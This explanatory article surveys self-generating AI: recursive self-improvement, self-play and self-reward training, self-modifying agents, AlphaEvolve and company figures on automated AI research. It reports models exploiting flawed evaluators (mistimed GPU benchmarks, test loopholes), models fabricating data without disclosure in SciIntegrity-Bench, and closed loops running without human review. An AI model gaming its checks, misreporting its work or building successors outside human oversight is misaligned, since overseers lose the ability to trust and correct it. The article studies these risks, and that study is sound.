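# Self-generating AI systems and the delegation of AI development beyond human direction

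## What self-generating AI means and what people delegate to it

Self-generating AI is AI that helps produce AI. Its products include training data, software tools, code, other AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by acting, checking the results and acting again) and successor models, which current models build wholly or in part. The term covers a language model that writes practice questions for a smaller model, and it would also cover a system that designed and trained its own replacement without consulting anyone.

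The large AI companies already delegate a growing share of their development work to AI systems, and some are working towards delegating all or nearly all of it. How much this affects human direction (people choosing the goals, judging the results and deciding which changes to adopt) depends on which parts of the work the companies delegate.

The ability of an AI system to copy itself is separate from its ability to improve itself, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where an evaluator determines what counts as better. An evaluator is anything that assesses the quality of a piece of work, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a human rater. Copying only produces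 more instances with the same abilities as the original, and a model can do much of the work on a stronger successor without copying itself.

### From Good's argument to company plans

The idea is about as old as the field. Self-improvement was on the proposed agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of AI research, according to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007). Hall also wrote that half a century of attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely had failed.

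The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, gave the argument its lasting form. In the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which machines would take over "all the problems of science and technology". Good thought this might end in utopia or in extermination. Six years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) restated the prediction as a deduction. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the machine has to be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that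 retellings often omit but Gizmodo includes.

The deduction doesn't establish how fast machines would improve, since a better designer might still find each further step harder than the last. It also starts from a machine that already outperforms people at everything, whereas the AI systems now used in AI research are very strong at some parts of the job and weaker at others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", took up the first gap. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, traces to his writings of 2001 and 2007 the definition that improvement is recursive when it increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that such a process should either flatline or "FOOM" (take off abruptly), and that progress at anything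 like a human pace was very unlikely. By 2013 he was treating the matter as an open problem about returns on investment. The abstract of his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013), identifies the key issue as how much further ability a mind gains by reinvesting the ability it has. Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), shared Yudkowsky's view that an AI could start improving itself after passing a certain threshold.

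In 2026 companies began using the phrase in announcements. In February OpenAI released a coding model that it said had helped to engineer itself, a statement quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at above 60 percent, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the company's history as a series of stages. People first wrote all the code, then copied snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now let agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents. The last stage, which the essay does not date, is "closing the loop", when models build and train models. This account differs from Bostrom's threshold in a way that matters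 for human direction, because people face a series of decisions, each small enough to look like ordinary engineering, rather than a single moment to watch for.

Companies and the press define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. Anthropic uses the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor "fully autonomously". Fortune (2026) describes the goal of OpenAI and others as models building the next generation "with little human intervention". In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports on its "progress toward RSI" and reserves "full RSI" for the end point. A company can therefore truthfully announce progress on RSI while its staff still make every large decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, sensibly recommends that anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement specify how much people are involved, and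 at which points.

### The improvement loop

All these definitions involve a four-step loop. Someone or something proposes a change to an AI system, implements it, evaluates the result and decides whether to adopt it. The next round then begins from the changed system.

Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that automates post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The system proposed changes to the training data and recipe, launched the training runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. It completed four rounds over several weeks with no person in the loop. The resulting 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, placing eighth out of roughly 4,000; the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while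 the external score stayed flat, and it then began counting a high internal score against a candidate. People had still set the objective and the range of changes it could try. Chen and colleagues consider it the published system closest to Anthropic's last stage.

A loop becomes recursive when it changes its own process for making improvements. An agent that finds a more efficient way to train models helps every later round of work, whereas one that improves a model's French makes that model better but the next round no faster. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robotics, applies this distinction strictly and finds that most of the work it covers achieves self-improvement, but few systems make a recursive update.

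None of this requires one program rewriting its own code. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the idea, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and suspects that there is less of one than the phrase implies (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The most useful answer is a whole research operation, made up of models, staff, automated tests and data centres. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds its mathematical model at this level. One consequence is that agents may run experiments day and night but contribute nothing to the loop if the results fail evaluation or never make it into a successor.

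### What improves, and who checks it

Chen and colleagues sort the research along two axes, the first being what the system improves. In the largest group, 393 papers, a system improves its behaviour in use by revising its answers or adding to its own tools and memory. Another 340 deal with training, where a model generates the data or rewards that then change its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). In 318 papers the system improves the evaluator, and in 139 it improves the research process. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

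The second axis is how far the loop is closed, which depends on who validates changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal does the routine checking while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

A chatbot that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it can improve its behaviour in use. If it is its own only critic, the loop is closed. This matters little, because any improvement disappears when the conversation ends, and the rewrite may be no better than the draft. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Newer systems mostly add an outside check, such as running the code.

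A model that trains on data it generates belongs under training. In STaR, a 2022 method, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, trains on those and starts again. An answer key filters the attempts and people examine the finished model, so this is usually a human-on-the-loop process. What the model learns stays in its weights, including any mistakes the answer key missed.

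An agent that designs a successor is working on the research process, and its place on the second axis depends on what people still review or decide. If an engineer reads every change, a human is in the loop. A-Evolve-Training ran as a closed loop within limits that people had set. A system that also chose its own objectives and released the result would go well beyond that. One can therefore tell little about the stakes from how closed a loop is without also knowing what it changes and how long the change lasts.

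Nearly all the papers in the survey fall in the middle, with a person auditing an automatic signal. This is good evidence about published research but weaker evidence about the leading companies because, as the survey acknowledges, outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish.

### Execution, judgement and the choice of goal

Both axes take the objective as given, and Chen and colleagues say their scheme cannot show whether that objective is still the right one. This is a serious omission for the question of human direction, because a person can separately delegate carrying out a task, judging its result and choosing the goal.

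Anthropic describes a similar progression in its own staff's careers. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next. Anthropic says its AI model, Claude, can now often handle the second kind of assignment, in which people supply only the goal, but remains well behind people in choosing goals. OpenAI described a similar division of work in September 2026, with its staff choosing the research goals, selecting the ideas and findings worth following up, and making the final decisions on whether to scale up, halt or release a system.

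A person who delegates only execution can still reject the work. If they also delegate judgement, they rely on the evaluator, and any flaw in it becomes a flaw in what the loop adopts. If they delegate the choice of goal too, the loop can keep improving at something no longer worth doing, even when its evaluator is accurate. A-Evolve-Training handled execution and judgement but did not choose its goal.

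In practice the boundaries blur. Nobody can test directly for "a more helpful model", so somebody has to write a proxy test, and that person decides part of the goal. Research judgement, the skill of picking worthwhile problems and knowing which results to trust, also falls into more than one category. Chen and colleagues separate judging proposed directions from coming up with them and noticing when a question is no longer worth pursuing. Judging proposals is a kind of checking, and researchers can measure how well AI does it. On one benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. There is no such benchmark yet for the other skills.

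### Why delegation moves authority

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegating a job involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing the work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. An agent that has to ask permission at every step saves its user very little work, so the user lets it make some decisions. A narrow task with a strict specification leaves the agent few decisions to make. In what the paper calls open-ended delegation, the agent may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals of its own choosing. It may also take over the delegating by assigning the pieces to other agents.

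Economists call this risk the principal–agent problem, in which the party doing the work may have different goals from the party who assigned it. With an AI agent, the problem arises even without a hidden motive if the reward its designers specified differs from their actual goal and the agent finds a way to earn the reward without achieving that goal.

People with authority are usually held responsible for how they use it. A manager who approves a bad decision can lose their job, but an AI agent has no job to lose. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without some equivalent arrangement, responsibility becomes so spread out that nobody can tell who holds it. The problem is worse in long chains. If a person instructs one agent, which instructs a second, which instructs a third, the person can't reasonably be expected to audit the third. The paper calls the result an "accountability vacuum". It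 proposes a "liability firebreak", a set point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

The first option works only if someone backs the agent financially. The paper describes markets where agents belonging to different owners trade services, and a bond or an insurer could provide that backing there. Inside an AI company, the agents all have the same owner, so the legal question is simpler, but the practical question of which person decided that a change should go into the next model is harder. Asking for fresh authority is the more relevant option there, and it helps only if the person who gives it understands the request. Otherwise that person ends up in what the paper, using researcher Madeleine Elish's term, calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for decisions they did not really control.

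The oversight gap is the difference between how much checking a process needs and how much it gets. If a laboratory's AI systems produce a thousand changes a day that need careful review, and the laboratory can carefully review only two hundred, it has an oversight gap even if every unreviewed change turns out to be harmless.

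## How AI systems help to make their successors

AI systems help make their successors by doing work that ranges from writing practice problems to running whole research projects. In each case, people still carry out some of the four steps of the improvement loop. How much people do depends largely on whether a machine can evaluate the result.

### Training on self-generated data

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Someone has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which introduces a method for training agents on long tasks, explains that this takes a lot of work because each task has to be hard but achievable, and its check has to withstand models that exploit loopholes. One team it cites spent five months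 generating data.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without human-written problems. The model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program, and the system records the output or, if the program crashes, discards it. As the solver, the same model sees part of the set (program, input and output) and must work out the missing piece. The interpreter then checks the answer, and training updates the model in both roles.

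The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails over several attempts, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. A problem that the solver gets right one time in four earns the proposer 0.75, while one it gets right three times in four earns 0.25. This pushes the proposer towards problems that the solver can only just manage. Larger coding models benefited more, with gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A successor, *MM-Zero* (2026), applies the idea to models that read images. It raised one model's score on visual mathematics from 50.7 to 54.1 percent in three rounds without outside data.

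People set up this kind of loop by choosing the environment, defining the types of task and writing the reward formulas, and they decide whether to use the finished model. Nobody looks at individual problems or answers, so the interpreter is the only outside check on the training.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what Python programs print, with and without a gate on the training pool. The gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent with the gate, but fell below 1 percent without it under every reward they tried.

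In runs where the model scored its own answers, they also tried letting through some of the programs that failed the check. Accuracy was 67.4 percent when none were admitted, 66.8 percent when 5 percent were, and 65.1 percent when 20 percent were. When 40 percent were admitted, it collapsed to 0.4 percent. The score on a broader test that included other tasks was still slightly higher than at the start of training, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the collapse.

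An example with invented numbers shows how errors reach the next round. Suppose a model writes 10,000 problems with answers in each round, and an imperfect checker, such as another model, accepts 95 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. In the first round, 60 percent of the answers are correct, but only 30 percent are correct in the second, where the problems are harder.

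| Illustrative figures | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct answers before checking | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct answers that pass | 5,700 | 2,850 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 400 | 700 |
| Share of candidates that pass | 61% | 35.5% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 6.6% | 19.7% |

The checker is equally accurate in both rounds, but the share of accepted examples that are wrong triples because the second round produces more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. If the developer pools the two rounds, the next model trains on 9,650 examples, of which 1,100 (about 11 percent) are wrong. A checker that passed only 1 percent of wrong answers would reduce the second round's share to 2.4 percent. A loop that keeps moving to harder problems therefore needs an increasingly strict checker.

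The damage from wrong examples depends on whether they follow a pattern. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of coding problems while randomly inverting some of the test results. Inverting up to 20 percent of them lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point on average, although the margin of uncertainty was larger than that, and inverting 40 percent lowered it much more. A simple calculation helps explain this tolerance. If each group of attempts has probability *p* of having all its results inverted, the expected training signal is (1 − 2*p*) times the clean one. The model therefore still gets 60 percent of the signal, in the right direction, when *p* is 20 percent, and none when *p* is 50 percent.

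Random errors partly cancel out, but a checker with a blind spot makes the same error every time, and the model can learn to exploit it. The controlled experiments did not cover that case. In a more realistic test, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a small language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704, though they ran this test only once. Self-play, in which a model trains on problems it sets itself, has a further weakness. Pu and colleagues point out that bad problems in the pool also influence which problems the model proposes next.

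Even with a strict gate, learning stalled late in Pu and colleagues' cleanest run, when fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems entered the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help. The researchers suggest periodically adding problems from outside, which would bring people, or at least human-made material, back into the process.

### When the model supplies its own score

For many tasks, no interpreter can check the answer, so self-reward methods use the model's own judgement instead. An early version, Self-Rewarding Language Models, had the model grade its own responses. Newer methods reward answers the model is confident in, or answers that agree with one another. For example, the model might answer the same question sixteen times, and each answer's reward would rise with the number of other answers that match it.

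*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and finds that they all improve the model at first and then make it worse. They differ only in when the collapse comes, which depends more on the starting model than on engineering choices. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that this happens because self-reward "sharpens" the model, making answers it already favours more likely. If nine of the sixteen answers are 42, training increases the probability of 42 whether or not it is correct. Once all sixteen agree, the reward is at its maximum and the model has nothing left to learn from that question.

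The method therefore works only to the extent that the starting model's confidence matches its accuracy. In Pu and colleagues' runs without a gate, the self-scored model was earning nearly full reward within about 200 training steps, while its accuracy was nearly zero. The collapse came sooner when the proposer had access to the true outputs, because it then wrote cleaner problems on which the solver's answers could more easily converge.

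Systems that set themselves harder problems can also lose accuracy in the answers they train on. R-Zero is a self-play system that uses the majority answer as its answer key. The estimated accuracy of that key fell from 79 to 63 percent, according to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026). In VisPlay, a similar system for images, accuracy fell from 72 to 61 percent over three rounds. The illustrative table shows the same effect with a stronger checker.

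There is evidence that a small amount of outside information can prevent collapse. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts with easy problems that have known answers and gradually moves to harder, unlabelled ones. The quality of its self-made answers improved over three rounds. With labels for only 10 percent of the data, the method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning that used all the labels. Pu and colleagues' strict gate had a similar effect. It guaranteed that each problem had a definite answer but didn't give the solver that answer. Their self-scored model reached 67 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for a model scored against true answers. The runs lasted at most 700 steps, so they don't rule out a later collapse.

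People still have to decide when to stop training under self-reward. The reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, so they need a test with known answers to find where accuracy peaks, even though self-reward was attractive mainly because it avoided the need for such answers. He et al. found self-reward safer on small, specific sets of problems, including when a model adapts to a batch of questions during use. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where no answer key exists, but still describes robust filtering as essential.

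### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, often called a harness, which includes the agent's instructions, tools and working procedures. An agent can edit its harness much as it would edit any other program, without the expense of training a new model.

The idea has a theoretical ancestor in the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly all changes to an AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of agents, which initially contains one simple agent with two tools, and repeats the following cycle:

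1. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tries the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

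After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had added a step in which they made several attempts and used a model to pick the best.

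Keeping weaker agents proved useful. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that scored below their parents, and a variant of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse. A variant in which the original agent made all the modifications also did worse, which suggests that improved agents were also better at making improvements. This is the best evidence of recursion here. But the system did not improve the language model, which stayed frozen, or the search procedure, which people had written.

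People also chose the benchmarks, confined the agents to isolated environments and monitored the changes, but did not approve each one. The process relied on the benchmark to check its progress, and a limited benchmark can overstate that progress. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, so some of the apparent gain was specific to those tasks. Other gains did carry over to new settings. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the original's score on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered, and raised a newer language model's SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated rounds could amplify bad behaviour.

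Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the self-modification procedure editable too. However, agents may gain little from writing their own guidance. On a benchmark of reusable "skills" (written procedures with accompanying code) that Chen and colleagues cite, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models produced no measurable gain.

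### Evolutionary search over programs

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents, while AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves programs that solve a particular problem, such as scheduling jobs in a data centre. Some of these programs reduce the cost of training the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

A person describes the problem and supplies an initial program and an evaluator that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then draws some of the better programs from a database and gives them to a language model, which writes modified versions. The evaluator runs and scores these, and the best go into the database as parents for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the ranking also preserves variety among the programs, so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

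Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system made one of the core calculations in training its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. A better scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. These savings are valuable at Google's scale but small as steps in a self-improvement loop. The training figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5 percent of training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. The reduction in engineering time may matter more for the pace of research, since optimising such code took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

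By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It had also taken only two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google Cloud made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

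Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part of the job. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. They often couldn't state everything they wanted until they saw a result that met the stated criteria but was still wrong.

Speed tests on GPU code show how an evaluator can fail even when the goal sounds simple. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) notes that large speed-ups on KernelBench, a popular benchmark, have often come from measurement errors. GPUs work in the background, so a badly placed timer can stop before the calculation has finished. Other programs took shortcuts that worked only on the narrow range of inputs in the test, and some looked fast because the comparison program was slow. *PACEvolve* (2026) had to modify the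 benchmark's script to guard against such exploits. An evolutionary search is especially good at finding these flaws because it tries many variations and keeps whatever scores highest.

Google adds further checks for important uses. For example, a change to a chip circuit went into the design only after verification showed that the circuit still worked correctly. People therefore set the goal, build the evaluator and decide what to adopt, while the system proposes and implements changes and does most of the evaluation. Newer systems also let the AI choose how to search. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent makes that choice, and people keep control mainly through the program that scores the results.

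### Agents that run research projects

Companies have so far described AI doing parts of a research project more often than the whole. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) calls the coding model the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training and propose fixes. The model also built tools that let them compare its behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used it to find bugs in its harness, and during the launch it adjusted the number of GPUs as traffic changed.

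Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines saying that Codex had built itself an overstatement, because other software companies already used AI for similar jobs. That seems right. The model helped with implementation and evaluation and proposed some changes, but OpenAI did not claim that the model chose the training method or decided when to release the result. The company also published no figure for the time saved. The announcement is still informative because it describes a leading company using a model on its own training run, not just on a research benchmark.

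Other systems attempt the whole research process. The AI Scientist, from 2024, generated ideas, ran machine-learning experiments, and wrote and reviewed papers at about $15 each. Its 2026 successors include POISE, which searches for new algorithms for training language models, and A-Evolve-Training. An external leaderboard exposed A-Evolve-Training's misleading internal score, but systems that write research papers usually have no comparable check.

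Chen and colleagues describe two tests of what happens without such a signal. In ResearchArena, leading coding agents carried out research from start to finish. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviews that also examined the code and results, and a further review by people, showed that these scores were too favourable.

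The second test, SciIntegrity-Bench, put seven leading models in situations where the only correct response was to admit failure. In 34.2 percent of cases, they did not. When the necessary data was missing, all seven made up data, but only some disclosed it. Removing the explicit pressure to finish the task sharply reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the models still made up data.

In most of this work, people still choose the research question and decide whether to believe the answer. Judging the answer is harder than it looks, because people who read only the finished paper learn how well an agent writes but little about whether its experiments support the conclusions.

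### Why automatic checking sets the pace

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that self-improving systems rely on from most to least reliable: formal checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step is valid; tests that run code; AI judges; and the model's own confidence. They find that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tend to use the more reliable signals, but they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

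This is partly because a quick, reliable check makes it worthwhile to generate many bad attempts. If one in a thousand candidate programs is an improvement, a person who has to read them all would probably do better to write the program themselves. An automatic test can find the good one overnight, and the next round can start from it. Without a reliable check, making a thousand attempts mainly increases the chance of selecting a program that only looks good.

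An outside check also gives the system information it didn't already have. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues cite, models from three providers revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models increasingly just reworded what they had. Adding a single verification step in the third round made the amount of new information rise again.

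Automated improvement can still be slow. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says that evaluation is often the slowest part of AlphaEvolve's process, and mentions a time limit of 1,000 seconds per program in one setting. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce and test 80 agents. Evaluating a change to how a large model learns may require training a model, which is slower and more expensive still. Progress on small, self-contained pieces of code is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI can improve the whole training process.

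The pattern is probably also somewhat weaker than it appears in published work. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers concentrate on mathematics and code because experiments there are quick and easy to publish, so other areas may look weaker partly because fewer people have tried them. Some groups are now trying to improve the checkers themselves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators alongside its agents, and another method trains a model to better verify its own answers. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this solves the problem or only moves it to the evaluation of the checkers, since a new checker must still be shown to be better than the old one.

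## How much of AI development has been handed over

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their development work AI systems now do. They have handed over most of the execution and a growing share of the decisions about which experiment to run next, but very few of the decisions about what to work on. People on every side of the debate cite these figures, often without saying what each one measures.

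### Writing code and running experiments

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers the lines of production software that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and the lines not traced to Claude include machine-generated files. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

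The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity, not quality.

Commenters on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, worked out a limit that helps interpret the eightfold figure. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, such as planning and meetings, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI sped up the other work too, or that much of the new code needs little planning and nobody would have bothered to write it before. Anthropic gives an example of the second kind. In April 2026, Claude made more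 than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the work wouldn't have happened without AI.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, which allows a cleaner comparison. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

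The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a gain in real training speed. The test still shows rapid improvement at a task with a clear goal and a quick automatic check.

OpenAI mainly reports how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read earlier values of about $50 in April and $150 in June off the company's chart. He guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive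 model would raise the dollar figure even if researchers gave it no more work, but the volume of work has grown too. In a separate account of agent use across the company, OpenAI reported that the median researcher's use, measured in output tokens (the units of text a model produces), was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

OpenAI also compares agents' hours with people's. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in August. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers a research organisation and Anthropic's covers a whole company. Both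 also count three hours an agent spends on a dead end the same as three hours spent fixing an important bug.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. This is a closer measure of research progress than spending or hours, but the company's computing resources had grown a lot since 2025, and researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even without agents.

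### Deciding what to try next

Anthropic tested the research judgement of Claude models using work sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 was judged better in 51 percent of cases, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64 percent.

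These were all moments when the person had gone astray, which made their choices easier to beat. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. With win rates of 64 and 20 percent, a model would match the person overall only if the person went astray at about 68 percent of all such moments. Experienced researchers presumably go astray less often than that.

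The second set of moments was a check on whether the judge favoured other Claude models, and the low win rate suggests that it didn't. However, the judge had information about what followed from the person's choice but had to predict what would have followed from the model's, which was never carried out. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is therefore good evidence that newer models give better advice when a researcher is stuck, but much weaker evidence that they could run the investigation.

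An outside test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), comes closer to that. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks and separates the thinking from the coding. The researcher, a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back, and the researcher decides what to try next. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them recently at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave each task to at least two of them. The models are measured against the best human attempt at each task.

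The main measure compares how much computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

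The models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because extra hours late in a run usually add little to the score, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score much sooner. Anyone who uses the three-month figure to forecast AI progress is assuming that speed matters more than the quality of the final result.

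Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the research literature, and it found no truly new ideas. Every submission followed a known recipe, combined published methods or modified a published method. The human experts' submissions contained no truly new ideas either, and 92 percent of them were known recipes or combinations. The lack of new ideas may therefore reflect the tasks as much as the models. The experts' clearest advantage was in accounting for random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

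Real research seldom comes with a ready-made score, so Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see the scores while they worked. Still, one would expect a drop of about half if AI judgement depends heavily on a reliable evaluator.

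### Whole pieces of work

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as a way for the public to follow how much AI contributes to building its own next version. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At level 4, where AI leads, it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, and at level 5 it needs no people.

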